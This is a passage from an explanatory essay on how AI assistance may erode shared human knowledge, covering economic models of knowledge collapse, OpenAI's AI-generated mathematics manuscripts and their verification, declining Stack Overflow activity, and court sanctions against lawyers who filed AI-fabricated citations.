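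In the model, human knowledge collapses only if effort is highly responsive and AI is very accurate, and some accuracy is usually beneficial. Kallel and El Louadi describe social media summaries that overstated this result, claiming the model proved that AI must destroy human knowledge and that greater accuracy is always worse.

Sharing knowledge among more people has no such drawback. If I is larger, the same effort adds more to the stock, and the larger stock encourages more effort. In the example with a response of 6, k = 1 leads to collapse. If twice as many people shared what they learned, k would be 2 and the long-run stock would be 2.83, as long as they started before the stock fell below about 0.26. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better pooling always raises welfare in the high-knowledge state and raises the accuracy at which knowledge collapses.

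Pooling gives diminishing returns, however. For very large groups, the collapse threshold rises only with the logarithm of the group's size. If α is 1.2, the group must become about 12 times as large to withstand each additional unit of AI accuracy.

### Where professional checking would enter

The baseline model has no checkers. People receive advice about their own cases, combine it with what they know, and act. Acemoglu and colleagues don't apply the model to professional checking, and doing so requires further assumptions.

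Checking can naturally be treated as a kind of learning effort. On that assumption, a recorded check, like the programmer's test and write-up, adds to the stock of general knowledge, while approval without examination adds nothing. A careful but unrecorded check adds to that stock only if the checker shares what she learned in some other way.

Suppose a profession's checks would add 2 a year to its stock of general knowledge if every checker wrote down what she learned. If only half of them do, the checks add 1 a year, and the stock settles at 2.70 instead of 3.58. The loss would be the same if everyone recorded their checks but learned half as much from them.

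The depth of a check may matter more than the baseline model implies. In that model, halving effort halves the contribution to general knowledge. But a quick check may be enough to spot a fault in one case, while only a thorough one reveals why such faults occur. An extension by Acemoglu and colleagues can represent this by making the contribution proportional to e^β instead of e, where e is effort. Collapse is then possible when the response of effort exceeds 4/β. If β is 2, halving effort leaves only a quarter of the contribution, and the threshold falls from 4 to 2. If β is 0.5, brief checks yield relatively more general knowledge, and the threshold rises to 8. No study described here measures β for any profession.

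The model also leaves out misleading records. In the model, people contribute only honest evidence, and everyone knows how reliable it is. In practice, a checker may accept an AI system's wrong explanation and publish it under her own name. Her profession could then lose knowledge through bad records as well as missing ones.

### Whether people really cut their effort so sharply

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to its payoff, which the collapse of shared knowledge depends on. A response of 4 is strong, meaning that people would cut their effort by about a third if the payoff fell by 10%. The response probably varies between fields, so an average for the whole economy could hide a few fields in which knowledge is at risk.

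This objection means that the model can't be used to predict collapse in any actual profession. It doesn't show that the response is weak, and Acemoglu and colleagues say that collapse depends on how strong the response is.

Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing firms or regions that introduce AI assistants at different times. Researchers would track what people contribute publicly, such as documentation and explanations, and would separate those who contribute less from those who stop. However, they could mistake a move to private chats and company wikis for a loss of knowledge. The same doubt applies to the fall in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, which the next section covers. Such studies also capture only the first few months or years, whereas collapse depends on how people behave in the long run.

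Kallel and El Louadi define effort elasticity as how strongly people cut their effort when AI becomes more accurate, but the model's critical value of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its payoff. A field estimate of Kallel and El Louadi's elasticity would therefore not settle whether knowledge can collapse, even if it were well above or below 4.

People might also spend the time AI saves them on harder problems and share what they learn. The model has only one kind of task, so it can't represent this. If the shift were large enough, AI could increase general knowledge while reducing effort on routine cases. Kallel and El Louadi count evidence of such a shift among the findings that would refute the model's central mechanism.

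Kallel and El Louadi also propose testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where general knowledge has declined. They expect it to, since AI systems learn from what people have written. This differs from the baseline model, in which AI advice about individual cases stays equally accurate however little general knowledge remains, but becomes useless because people no longer understand enough to act on it. If AI advice stayed accurate for decades, that would count against Kallel and El Louadi's version but not against the baseline.

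In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and people later had similar fears about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think these false alarms should lower expectations that shared knowledge will collapse. But they concede that earlier tools mostly stored and spread people's reasoning, whereas an AI system can do the reasoning for people.

### Whether AI can add to general knowledge itself

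In the baseline, only people produce general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption, and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures have become part of what biologists know. They add AI's contribution to a simplified law of motion of their own:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λE[e] + γA(a)

In this equation, G is the stock of general knowledge and G′ is next period's stock. δ (delta) is the share of G that goes out of date each period, E[e] is people's average effort, and λ is what that effort adds. A(a) is the output of an AI system with accuracy a, and γ (gamma) is the rate at which that output becomes general knowledge. In the baseline, γ = 0.

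For example, if δ is 0.1 and people contribute 0.08 per period, the stock of general knowledge settles at 0.8. If AI leads people to contribute only 0.05, the stock falls to 0.5, but if AI also adds 0.03 of its own, the stock stays at 0.8. If AI added more than 0.03, better AI would increase general knowledge.

AI could also reduce the effort people need to contribute to shared knowledge. A developer might solve a problem and have an AI system turn her notes into documentation in a minute. This raises λ, so half the effort could yield the same contribution. But the gain depends on her having understood the problem. If an AI system writes up a repair that nobody examined, the write-up contains only what the system already produced.

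Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection with an extension in which AI generates "synthetic data", new evidence about the general fact that doesn't rely on human effort. This evidence adds a constant amount to the stock each period, so the stock can no longer fall to zero. In the worked example, if people made no effort, the stock would settle at 0.95 with a constant of 0.1 and at 2.70 with a constant of 1.

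In this extension, more accurate AI advice still lowers the stock of shared knowledge, but only because the amount of synthetic data stays fixed as the advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution grow with its accuracy, so the extension doesn't fully answer them.

AI's contribution to general knowledge is likely to differ between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to be most useful where a computer can confirm a result, as with games, algorithms and formal proofs. In fields without such a test, AI-generated claims may just repeat what AI systems already contain. People must check these claims before others can rely on them, so AI's contribution in those fields would depend on how much people can check.

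In another extension, better AI also pools people's knowledge more effectively. The stock of shared knowledge still approaches zero at very high accuracy unless pooling improves extremely fast. If α is 1.2, each additional unit of accuracy would have to multiply the effective size of the group by about 12.

### Professional standards and older experts

Doctors and lawyers may keep making an effort however good AI becomes. Kallel and El Louadi cite liability, licensing, reputation and the satisfaction of doing a job well as reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less responsive to improvements in AI and a collapse of shared knowledge less likely.

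Licensing and liability mainly protect the effort a professional puts into her own cases. A licence shows that she has trained, and liability gives her a reason to avoid harming her patient or client. Neither rewards her for explaining an unusual case to strangers. A profession could therefore keep making good decisions while contributing less to general knowledge, unless its standards also require members to report what they find.

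Comparing professions could test the argument. If it is right, public sharing should decline most where people work only for the immediate result, and least where licences and reputations sustain their effort. Kallel and El Louadi say that an equal decline everywhere would count against the theory.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike. A new group of people arrives each period, and they learn only to solve their own cases. Real societies also have older experts whose main work is passing on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who some anthropologists think helped the young survive during human evolution, long after having their own children. AI advice doesn't remove these experts' reason to teach, because they don't teach to solve cases of their own.

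Adding these dedicated experts to the model has the same mathematical effect as adding synthetic data. They keep contributing when everyone else stops, so the stock can't fall to zero. How much this helps depends on how far AI has weakened other people's effort. In the example with a response of 6 and k = 1, an expert contribution of 0.01 a year would hold the stock at about 1 instead of zero. With k = 0.5, the same contribution would hold it at only 0.38.

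Robbins suggests giving senior practitioners a permanent role auditing AI output and turning the errors they find into new standards and documentation. Of the proposals for preventing collapse, this one is closest to professional checking. But today's senior practitioners learned by doing beginners' work. If firms give that work to AI, as the previous section described, there may be fewer people to take over the role, and the auditors' contribution to shared knowledge would decline a generation later.

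### Limiting the accuracy of AI on purpose

Because welfare falls when AI is too accurate, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator that adds random noise to AI advice. If the stock of knowledge is low, the regulator first withholds AI advice completely, so that people work harder and the stock recovers. It then caps the accuracy of the advice at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare. MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, presents both phases as generally necessary. In the paper, however, the temporary ban is unnecessary if the stock is already high enough, and the cap is unnecessary if AI is still less accurate than the best level.

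The case for this policy is weak in practice, even if the model is right about how knowledge declines. To set the cap, a regulator would have to know how strongly effort responds and how fast general knowledge goes out of date. A cap that is too high may not prevent collapse, and one that is too low needlessly makes decisions worse.

The harm from noise would also be immediate. In the model, advice with a precision of 4 is close enough to the truth about 95% of the time, and halving its precision lowers this to 84%. People in the model know exactly how noisy the advice is, so they rely less on noisier advice. But many of the physicians and radiologists in the experiments described earlier followed wrong advice, so deliberately degrading it could lead to more misdiagnoses without making anyone study harder.

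The paper compares policies by their average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during a ban of any finite length don't affect the result. Those losses would presumably matter to a patient who went without a good diagnosis during the ban.

Kallel and El Louadi add political objections to a general cap on accuracy. No developer wants to make its product worse, and a country that imposed a cap alone would fall behind. Accuracy is also hard to define in law, because a system can be accurate on one task and poor on another. They think limits or warnings within particular professions would be more feasible.

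A profession could instead ask people to judge each case before they see the AI's answer. That would leave the advice intact, but it wouldn't be enough in the model, where people already choose their effort before the advice arrives and work less because they know it is coming. The rule would help only if someone made sure that the first judgement involved real work.

Better pooling avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to degrade a product and a single country or profession can start on its own. Kallel and El Louadi therefore prefer it to a cap. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, also favours it, and calls for public institutions that reward people for checking claims as well as for making new ones. He doubts that markets will provide this, because firms can sell predictions about individuals much more easily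 than a common stock of tested knowledge. He also expects resistance from countries such as the United States, whose economies profit from those sales.

### Models of how people and AI pool knowledge

In the knowledge-collapse model, pooling always helps because it combines independent evidence. Other models from 2026 suggest that the value of pooling depends on how people and AI systems do it.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies people who each start with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. An AI system forms a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and feeds it back to them. The measure of success is how close the group's eventual shared belief comes to the simple average of all the original evidence.

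If the AI system updates too quickly, it learns from beliefs that it has just influenced and amplifies groups whose members mostly listen to each other. Its designers could weight the groups differently to correct for this. If updating is slow enough, there is a range of weights that improves on having no AI in all the social networks considered, but beyond a certain speed no such range exists. Separate systems for particular topics or communities improve learning in every case studied, and replacing them with a single global system makes people less well informed about at least one topic.

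This model can't show whether knowledge collapses for lack of effort, because nobody in it chooses how hard to work and no new evidence arrives after the start. It does suggest that a profession should be careful about pooling all its knowledge through one AI system that it constantly retrains.

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models an online archive to which people and AI contribute. The model tracks the archive's size and quality, the skill of people and of the AI system, and the number of questions people ask the system. When people contribute ten times as readily as AI and learn mainly from the archive, the archive and human skill grow. When AI contributes ten times as readily as people, and people learn mainly from its answers, the quality of the archive, human skill and the AI's skill all decline.

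The archive has a gate that represents editors and reviewers. In one simulation, a stricter gate prevents the decline even though AI contributes more readily than people do. But AI's rate in that simulation is only slightly higher than people's (0.30 against 0.25). In the worst case it is ten times as high, so the simulation doesn't show that a strict gate would be enough then.

The gate is also a crude version of checking. It adjusts how much AI content gets in based on the AI system's overall accuracy, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who catches individual errors would improve the content that gets in, so the model may understate how much careful checking can help.

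Another approach starts from Rogers' paradox, an old puzzle about imitation. Copying saves effort, but as more people copy, fewer find things out for themselves, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and colleagues found the same paradox in simulations where people could copy an AI system. The paradox disappeared when people could work out the problem themselves after a copied answer failed. The programmer did roughly this when the AI system's repair failed her test.

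## How documenting and explaining AI results adds to shared knowledge

The models in the previous section mostly assume that some of what one person learns reaches other people. At the online shop, what the programmer learned reached others through her test and the half page she posted for other programmers. Somebody also has to keep that page up to date.

Recording, explaining, sharing and maintaining a result each add something the others don't. The test alone would show her colleagues that the first repair fails, but not why. If she explained the cause in a private message, only one colleague would benefit. And if the payment company stops accepting unique keys and nobody updates the page, readers will copy a repair that no longer works.

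A correct result can fall short of shared knowledge. This is especially clear in mathematics, where a computer can now certify a proof that nobody has explained.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's paid services.

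OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying what some results depended on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

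OpenAI documented these corrections well. Each withdrawn manuscript has a note explaining the gap, and the company said it would keep earlier versions public. A mathematician who has built on one of the three papers can find out which step failed and whether her own work uses it. If OpenAI had deleted the files, she might have kept relying on the paper.

### What a formal proof certifies

About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that a program called the kernel checks the proof against a precisely stated proposition, within a specified set of definitions and assumptions. If the kernel accepts the proof, no referee needs to check the steps, however many there are.

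Someone still has to check that the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. Suppose a paper claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean version covers only numbers below a million. Lean's kernel would accept a proof of the narrower claim, but the general claim would remain unproven. An extra assumption in the code could also make the proven result weaker than the one in the paper.

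Confirming the proposition is usually much less work than checking the proof. Kallel and El Louadi examined another release of AI-written results, in which the statements a person must audit were a small fraction of what the kernel had checked. Formal proof therefore saves a lot of checking, provided somebody reads those statements.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows why documenting and explaining AI results matters. Mathematicians have long asked whether solutions always stay well behaved. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and accompanying Lean code, claiming that they don't. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), before relying on the code, outsiders would need to compile it in a clean environment, examine the code and assumptions it imports, and confirm that its statements match the official prize problem.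 By 20 September, nobody seemed to have announced completing these checks.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the code with the written proof and found that the code is not a faithful translation. In one place, the code proves a weaker statement, and it often imposes stronger conditions on the functions involved. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

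The result may well be right. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study with this finding, thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the computer-checked proof exists only as code, and anyone who reads the paper to learn why the result is true is studying a proof that no computer has checked.

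Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a formal proof also can't show that a result is new or important. More than half of the main results in the October release had no formal proof when OpenAI published them.

### Who has examined the papers

The published reactions come mainly from individual mathematicians who looked at papers in their own fields. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, went through 30 papers on number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

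The writing varies in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who was pleased to find one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't understand the paper.

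An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that this group confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it has not endorsed them. If a specialist needed 20 hours per manuscript, reviewing all 722 once would take about 14,400 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

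OpenAI left out information that would help readers decide what to check first. The advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave an average for computing but no figures for individual problems, and it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland also wants a list of the problems the model failed to solve. Such a list would show mathematicians which kinds of problem the model handles badly, so they could check its claims in those areas more carefully.

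### What a human explanation adds

People can do more with a correct result when they also know why it is correct. For example, a computer can add the numbers from 1 to 100 and confirm that the total is 5,050. The total can be explained by grouping the numbers into 50 pairs, 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, each of which adds up to 101. Someone who has seen this explanation can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 without a computer, and may think of pairing when she meets a different sum.

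Such ideas are harder to find in research proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* notes that opaque or redundant derivations burden later researchers, who have to work out what the proof depends on and what it establishes. They must also separate the mathematical structure from features that come only from how the AI produced or formalised the proof. If ten groups want to build on an unexplained proof, each may have to do this work.

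Explaining a proof also helps the person explaining it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that working through a hard problem can produce new techniques and show connections between fields. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Fields Medallist Akshay Venkatesh worries AI may cause mathematicians to lose direct experience of understanding. Many of his colleagues want results explained more carefully, and a joint statement with more than 8,000 signatures complained that OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes result too quickly to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

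An unexplained proof can still be valuable. If the formal statement is right, other mathematicians can use the result, and nobody needs to spend years trying to prove the opposite. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, which others can explain later. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks their publication began a new era for mathematics.

Publishing early at least lets outsiders start explaining the result. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another prize problem, the existence of the Yang–Mills theory used in physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The delay may keep a false proof from spreading, but until it ends, nobody else can find errors in the proof or learn techniques from it. Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested, as a compromise, first announcing the October manuscripts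 that had Lean proofs.

### Finding earlier work on the Erdős problems

A good explanation helps only the people who find it. The website ErdosProblems.com, run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, lists questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and records whether anyone has answered them. People can comment on each problem's page. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician van Doorn posted progress he had made without AI on Problem 1102 and received a reply the same day. Later visitors can read partial results like his, which might never have become a paper.

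The site also records what AI has contributed. Storyboard18 reports that several problems changed from "open" to "solved" within weeks, and that AI systems are credited in many of the solutions. In some cases AI made progress by itself, and in others it helped by finding earlier literature. Both are useful, but only a new proof adds to what mathematicians collectively know, while a rediscovered paper makes existing results easier to find.

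Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, GPT-5 had actually found existing papers, and Weil's post was later deleted. Bloom, who maintains the record of the problems, explained that he marked a problem as open when he didn't know of a solution, which didn't mean that none existed. The record was therefore limited by his knowledge of the literature, and GPT-5's search made it more accurate once people understood what it had found.

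Missing citations hide where an idea came from. In August 2026, OpenAI announced results by its model Astra on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The easiest way to understand such a proof may be to read the paper where a person first explained the idea, and a missing citation makes that paper harder to find.

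### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

A programmer whose shop charged customers twice might once have asked for help on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Anyone with the same problem could then find the answer. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get help sooner, but nobody else sees the exchange.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) measured this shift over the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, as Kallel and El Louadi report. A general loss of interest in asking programming questions online should have affected those platforms and regions too, so the comparison suggests that ChatGPT caused the decline. Activity has since fallen further, to levels last seen years earlier.

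The fall doesn't show that programmers have stopped reasoning about their problems, because they may now be doing it in private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi add that some of this reasoning may end up in the data that AI companies use for training.

When reasoning moves from public to private records, outsiders lose access to it. A programmer who works out a fault with a chatbot's help and explains it in her company's wiki has learned something, and her colleagues can learn it too, but programmers at other companies can't find her explanation. If an AI company trains on her chat, a later model might reproduce some of it, but readers couldn't see who had worked it out, and other programmers couldn't correct it in public. If she just copied the chatbot's answer, she may have done no reasoning of her own to record.

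Wikipedia, which volunteers write, faces a different change, because AI systems summarise its articles for people who never visit the site. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In an AI-Generated Internet, Human Judgment Becomes a Competitive Advantage* reports that Wikipedia's page views fell by 8% in 2025 as AI summaries took over from search results. People who read a summary still benefit from the editors' work, but they may not see the sources, and they can't correct a mistake as they could on Wikipedia. The fall in page views doesn't show whether fewer people now edit. It is worrying mainly because volunteers usually have to visit a site before they start improving it.

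Wikipedia has also banned the use of large language models to generate or rewrite its content. It has long required every addition to have a source that readers can check. Chris Albon of the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates the site, says that editors quickly find and delete poor AI text. Editors still use smaller AI models to detect vandalism, classify articles and suggest edits. The ban protects editors' time, because an AI system can write an article in seconds, while a person may need hours to check it against its sources. But it also prevents careful contributors who understand a subject from using a language model to write about it.

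### Study materials with a named checker

When an expert checks material that many people will use, those people don't each have to check it. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied this in a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK university. In 2024/25, the lecturer for the second half of the course used Google's NotebookLM, which works only from the documents it is given, to make podcasts, answers to common questions, and study guides with quizzes. A teaching assistant compared every item with the course materials and had the tool redo anything that was vague or didn't match them. The students knew her from tutorials, and the materials named her as the checker.

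The first half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Each year, 85 students took one examination with 50 marks for each half, so Dang and Nguyen could measure how the gap in marks between the halves changed from one year to the next.

| Half of the course | Average mark, 2023/24 | Average mark, 2024/25 | Students below 30, 2023/24 | Students below 30, 2024/25 |
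|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, never had AI materials | 35.87 | 34.26 | 6 | 16 |
| Second, had AI materials in 2024/25 | 34.12 | 34.85 | 20 | 9 |

The second half's average rose by 0.73 marks while the first half's fell by 1.61, a relative gain of 2.34 marks. About three quarters of this gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students. The clearest change was around 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, which many UK employers require. The share of students below 30 marks fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the first half. There was no significant change at any threshold above 31 marks.

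Dang and Nguyen argue that weaker students gain most because they are the least able to check AI material themselves. The results fit this explanation. But no group received the same materials unchecked, so the extra podcasts and quizzes might have helped these students even without the teaching assistant's work.

The average gain also depends on a few low marks. When the researchers left out the five students with the lowest second-half marks in the earlier year, it shrank to 1.56 marks and was no longer statistically significant. The fall in the share below 30 remained, but nearly half of that figure comes from worse results in the first half of the course. Students may have moved revision time to the half with new materials, which would produce this pattern even if they learned no more overall. Such a shift should have weakened the correlation between marks in the two halves. The correlation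 became stronger instead, though that could be due to chance.

Interviews and feedback from 36 students suggest that the checker's name mattered. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Some said the label freed them to concentrate on understanding the subject, and one said it made him more critical.

The staff estimated that they spent half an hour on each week's materials, or about 2.5 hours over five weeks, and that most of this time went to checking. If the 85 students had each spent an hour checking instead, it would have taken 85 hours in total, and the students knew less about the subject. Dang and Nguyen warn that the label could stay in place after the checking has become careless. They recommend recording who checked what, and when.

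### Why people document too little

The teaching assistant's 2.5 hours benefited a whole class, but Dang and Nguyen note that universities often don't count such work in staff workloads. The programmer's write-up also took time that mostly benefited others, which is the learning externality described earlier.

Documentation may also harm the expert who writes it, by helping to train the AI system that replaces her. Catalini and colleagues describe this as the codifier's curse. An expert who expects it might keep her best explanations to herself.

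Catalini and colleagues think that experts will share what they know because it is rational for each of them, even though sharing erodes the value of their expertise. In an example with invented numbers, two experts know the same things, and their firm offers each of them $1,000 to write them down. Losing her job would cost either expert $60,000. If one of them writes, each becomes 1.5 percentage points more likely to lose her job. If both write, the increase is 2 points for each.

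If her colleague refuses to write notes, an expert who accepts gains $1,000 and takes on an expected loss of $900. If her colleague accepts, his notes already cause most of the damage, and hers add an expected loss of only $300. She should therefore accept either way, and so should her colleague. But if both accept, each gains $1,000 and loses an expected $1,200, so both would have been better off if neither had written anything.

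In this example, the firm gets the documentation unless the experts refuse to provide it, but the public may never see it. Catalini and colleagues describe the resulting records as proprietary, so the experts' knowledge can become training data without other firms or beginners being able to learn from it.

### Credit, registers, maintenance and AI help

Employers and journals could give people more credit for finding and explaining errors. A mathematician who finds a sign error that undermines three papers saves others from building on them, but she may not get a publication for it. If every correction counted equally, she might get more credit for reporting a hundred misprints than for spending a month on one deep error. Credit should therefore depend on how much other work relies on the corrected step, and somebody has to judge that.

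Credit also requires an accurate account of who did what. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that a person shouldn't claim authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely. A record could name the system that produced the proof and, separately, the people who formalised, corrected or explained it. A mathematician who makes an AI proof understandable could then get credit for the explanation without claiming the proof as her own.

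Shared error registers would spare people from diagnosing the same fault repeatedly. Retraction Watch already maintains a public database of withdrawn scientific papers. Suppose an AI system makes the same payment mistake at 30 firms, and each firm needs four hours to find the cause, or 120 hours in total. If the first firm takes one more hour to write a register entry, and each of the others needs half an hour to find and apply it, the total falls to about 20 hours. The first firm is an hour worse off, and it has told its competitors and customers about its mistake. Anonymous entries would reduce that concern but make it harder to ask the author a question.

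A register of AI mistakes needs maintenance because a new version of the system may no longer make a recorded mistake, or may make it in a different form. Volunteers do much of this kind of work on Wikipedia. Payment could make maintenance more dependable, especially if maintainers receive a salary for keeping entries accurate rather than a fee for each new one. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat reliable reference data as a public good, which would make sense because most of the benefit goes to people outside the firm that paid for it. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on AI-produced mathematics but has given no dates. These events could help people understand the manuscripts, though someone would also have to maintain the explanations afterwards.

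As discussed in the previous section, AI can make it less work for someone who understands a result to write it up, but the cases above show that its drafts still need checking. The first draft of the economics materials was usable, but it wasn't fit to release until the teaching assistant corrected it. OpenAI had people edit the write-up of one of its most prominent results, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. AI translated the mathematics of the Navier–Stokes proof into code very quickly, but outside researchers had to discover that the code and the paper differed. They also asked ChatGPT-6 about one of the mismatches, and its answer agreed with theirs, so AI may help people find such problems too.

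## Who is responsible for AI-generated work that a professional signs

Students in the economics course trusted the AI-generated study guides because the guides named the person who had checked them. A signature on a legal brief, a medical report or a set of accounts reassures readers in a similar way. The signer claims that she examined the work, is competent to judge it, and will answer for it if it is wrong.

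When oversight is shallow, the third claim can be true even though the first two are false. If a beginner at the online shop had approved the faulty payment repair without reading it, the shop could still have held her responsible for the double charges. But she would not have examined the code, and she might not have found the fault even if she had. A signer can take responsibility after something goes wrong, but she has to examine the work beforehand for the examination to protect anyone.

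Anyone can look up a court case, so if a lawyer files a document that cites a fabricated one, almost certainly nobody looked it up.

### The Ayinde ruling

*Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is an English High Court ruling of 6 June 2025 on two such cases. In the first, a barrister had signed a claim against Haringey council over temporary housing. The claim cited five cases that didn't exist, one of them under the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. It also misstated the law by treating the council as obliged to house people during a review, which the statute permits but does not require.

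The barrister denied using AI to prepare the claim, though she later said she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court never established where the five cases came from. It thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and then untruthfully denied it.

A law centre had hired the barrister, and its solicitor didn't normally check barristers' citations. When the council's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find the cases she had cited, she drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The solicitor told a colleague to send it after changing "I" and "me" to "we". In doing so, he took joint responsibility for the reply without finding out whether the cases existed. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and the High Court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

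In the second case, a man was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. His solicitor filed legal research that the client had done himself, partly with AI tools. The court's staff listed 45 citations, and 18 were to cases that didn't exist. Many of the real cases didn't contain the words quoted from them or didn't support the argument. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge handling the application. The court accepted that the solicitor hadn't known any of this, but referred him to his regulator for failing to check.

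Under the ruling, lawyers who rely on research done with AI, whether by themselves or by someone else, must first check it against authoritative sources. The court compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It doubted that telling an AI tool not to answer when unsure, as a tribunal had suggested, would make much difference.

Looking up a citation in the National Archives' free database is enough to expose a fake case. Checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it and understanding the law, so this part of the check also depends on the signer's competence.

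The ruling also explains how the penalty depends on what the lawyer knew. Contempt of court, which can lead to prison, requires that she knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. Carelessness alone isn't contempt, so a lawyer who signs an unread brief, honestly believing it is sound, is more likely to face a costs order and disciplinary proceedings.

### Sanctions in other courts

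American courts have imposed a wide range of penalties. A judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 in May 2026 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A law clerk had found fabricated quotations in the lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the AI system Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

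A New York lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief didn't exist. After the court questioned the first fake citations, he filed more. The judge said she didn't oppose the use of AI, but she found that he had acted in bad faith, and she entered judgment against his client. In October 2026 she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

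Another New York lawyer let other people use his login to file papers that he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. The papers carried his typed signature, and one passage still included an AI tool's introduction to its "revised and more coherent version" of the text. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026), the court first punished him and his client for abusing the legal process, and treated the AI text as evidence that he had given up duties he couldn't delegate. It later imposed a separate sanction for fabricated citations.

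The lawyers who received the harshest penalties had usually been dishonest as well as failing to check their work. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) suspended a lawyer for six months, matching a federal court's suspension for AI-invented material and false statements about his use of AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four fabricated cases and had committed other violations. The Louisiana lawyer approved work he hadn't read but admitted it, and his penalty was far smaller.

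### What the count of cases measures

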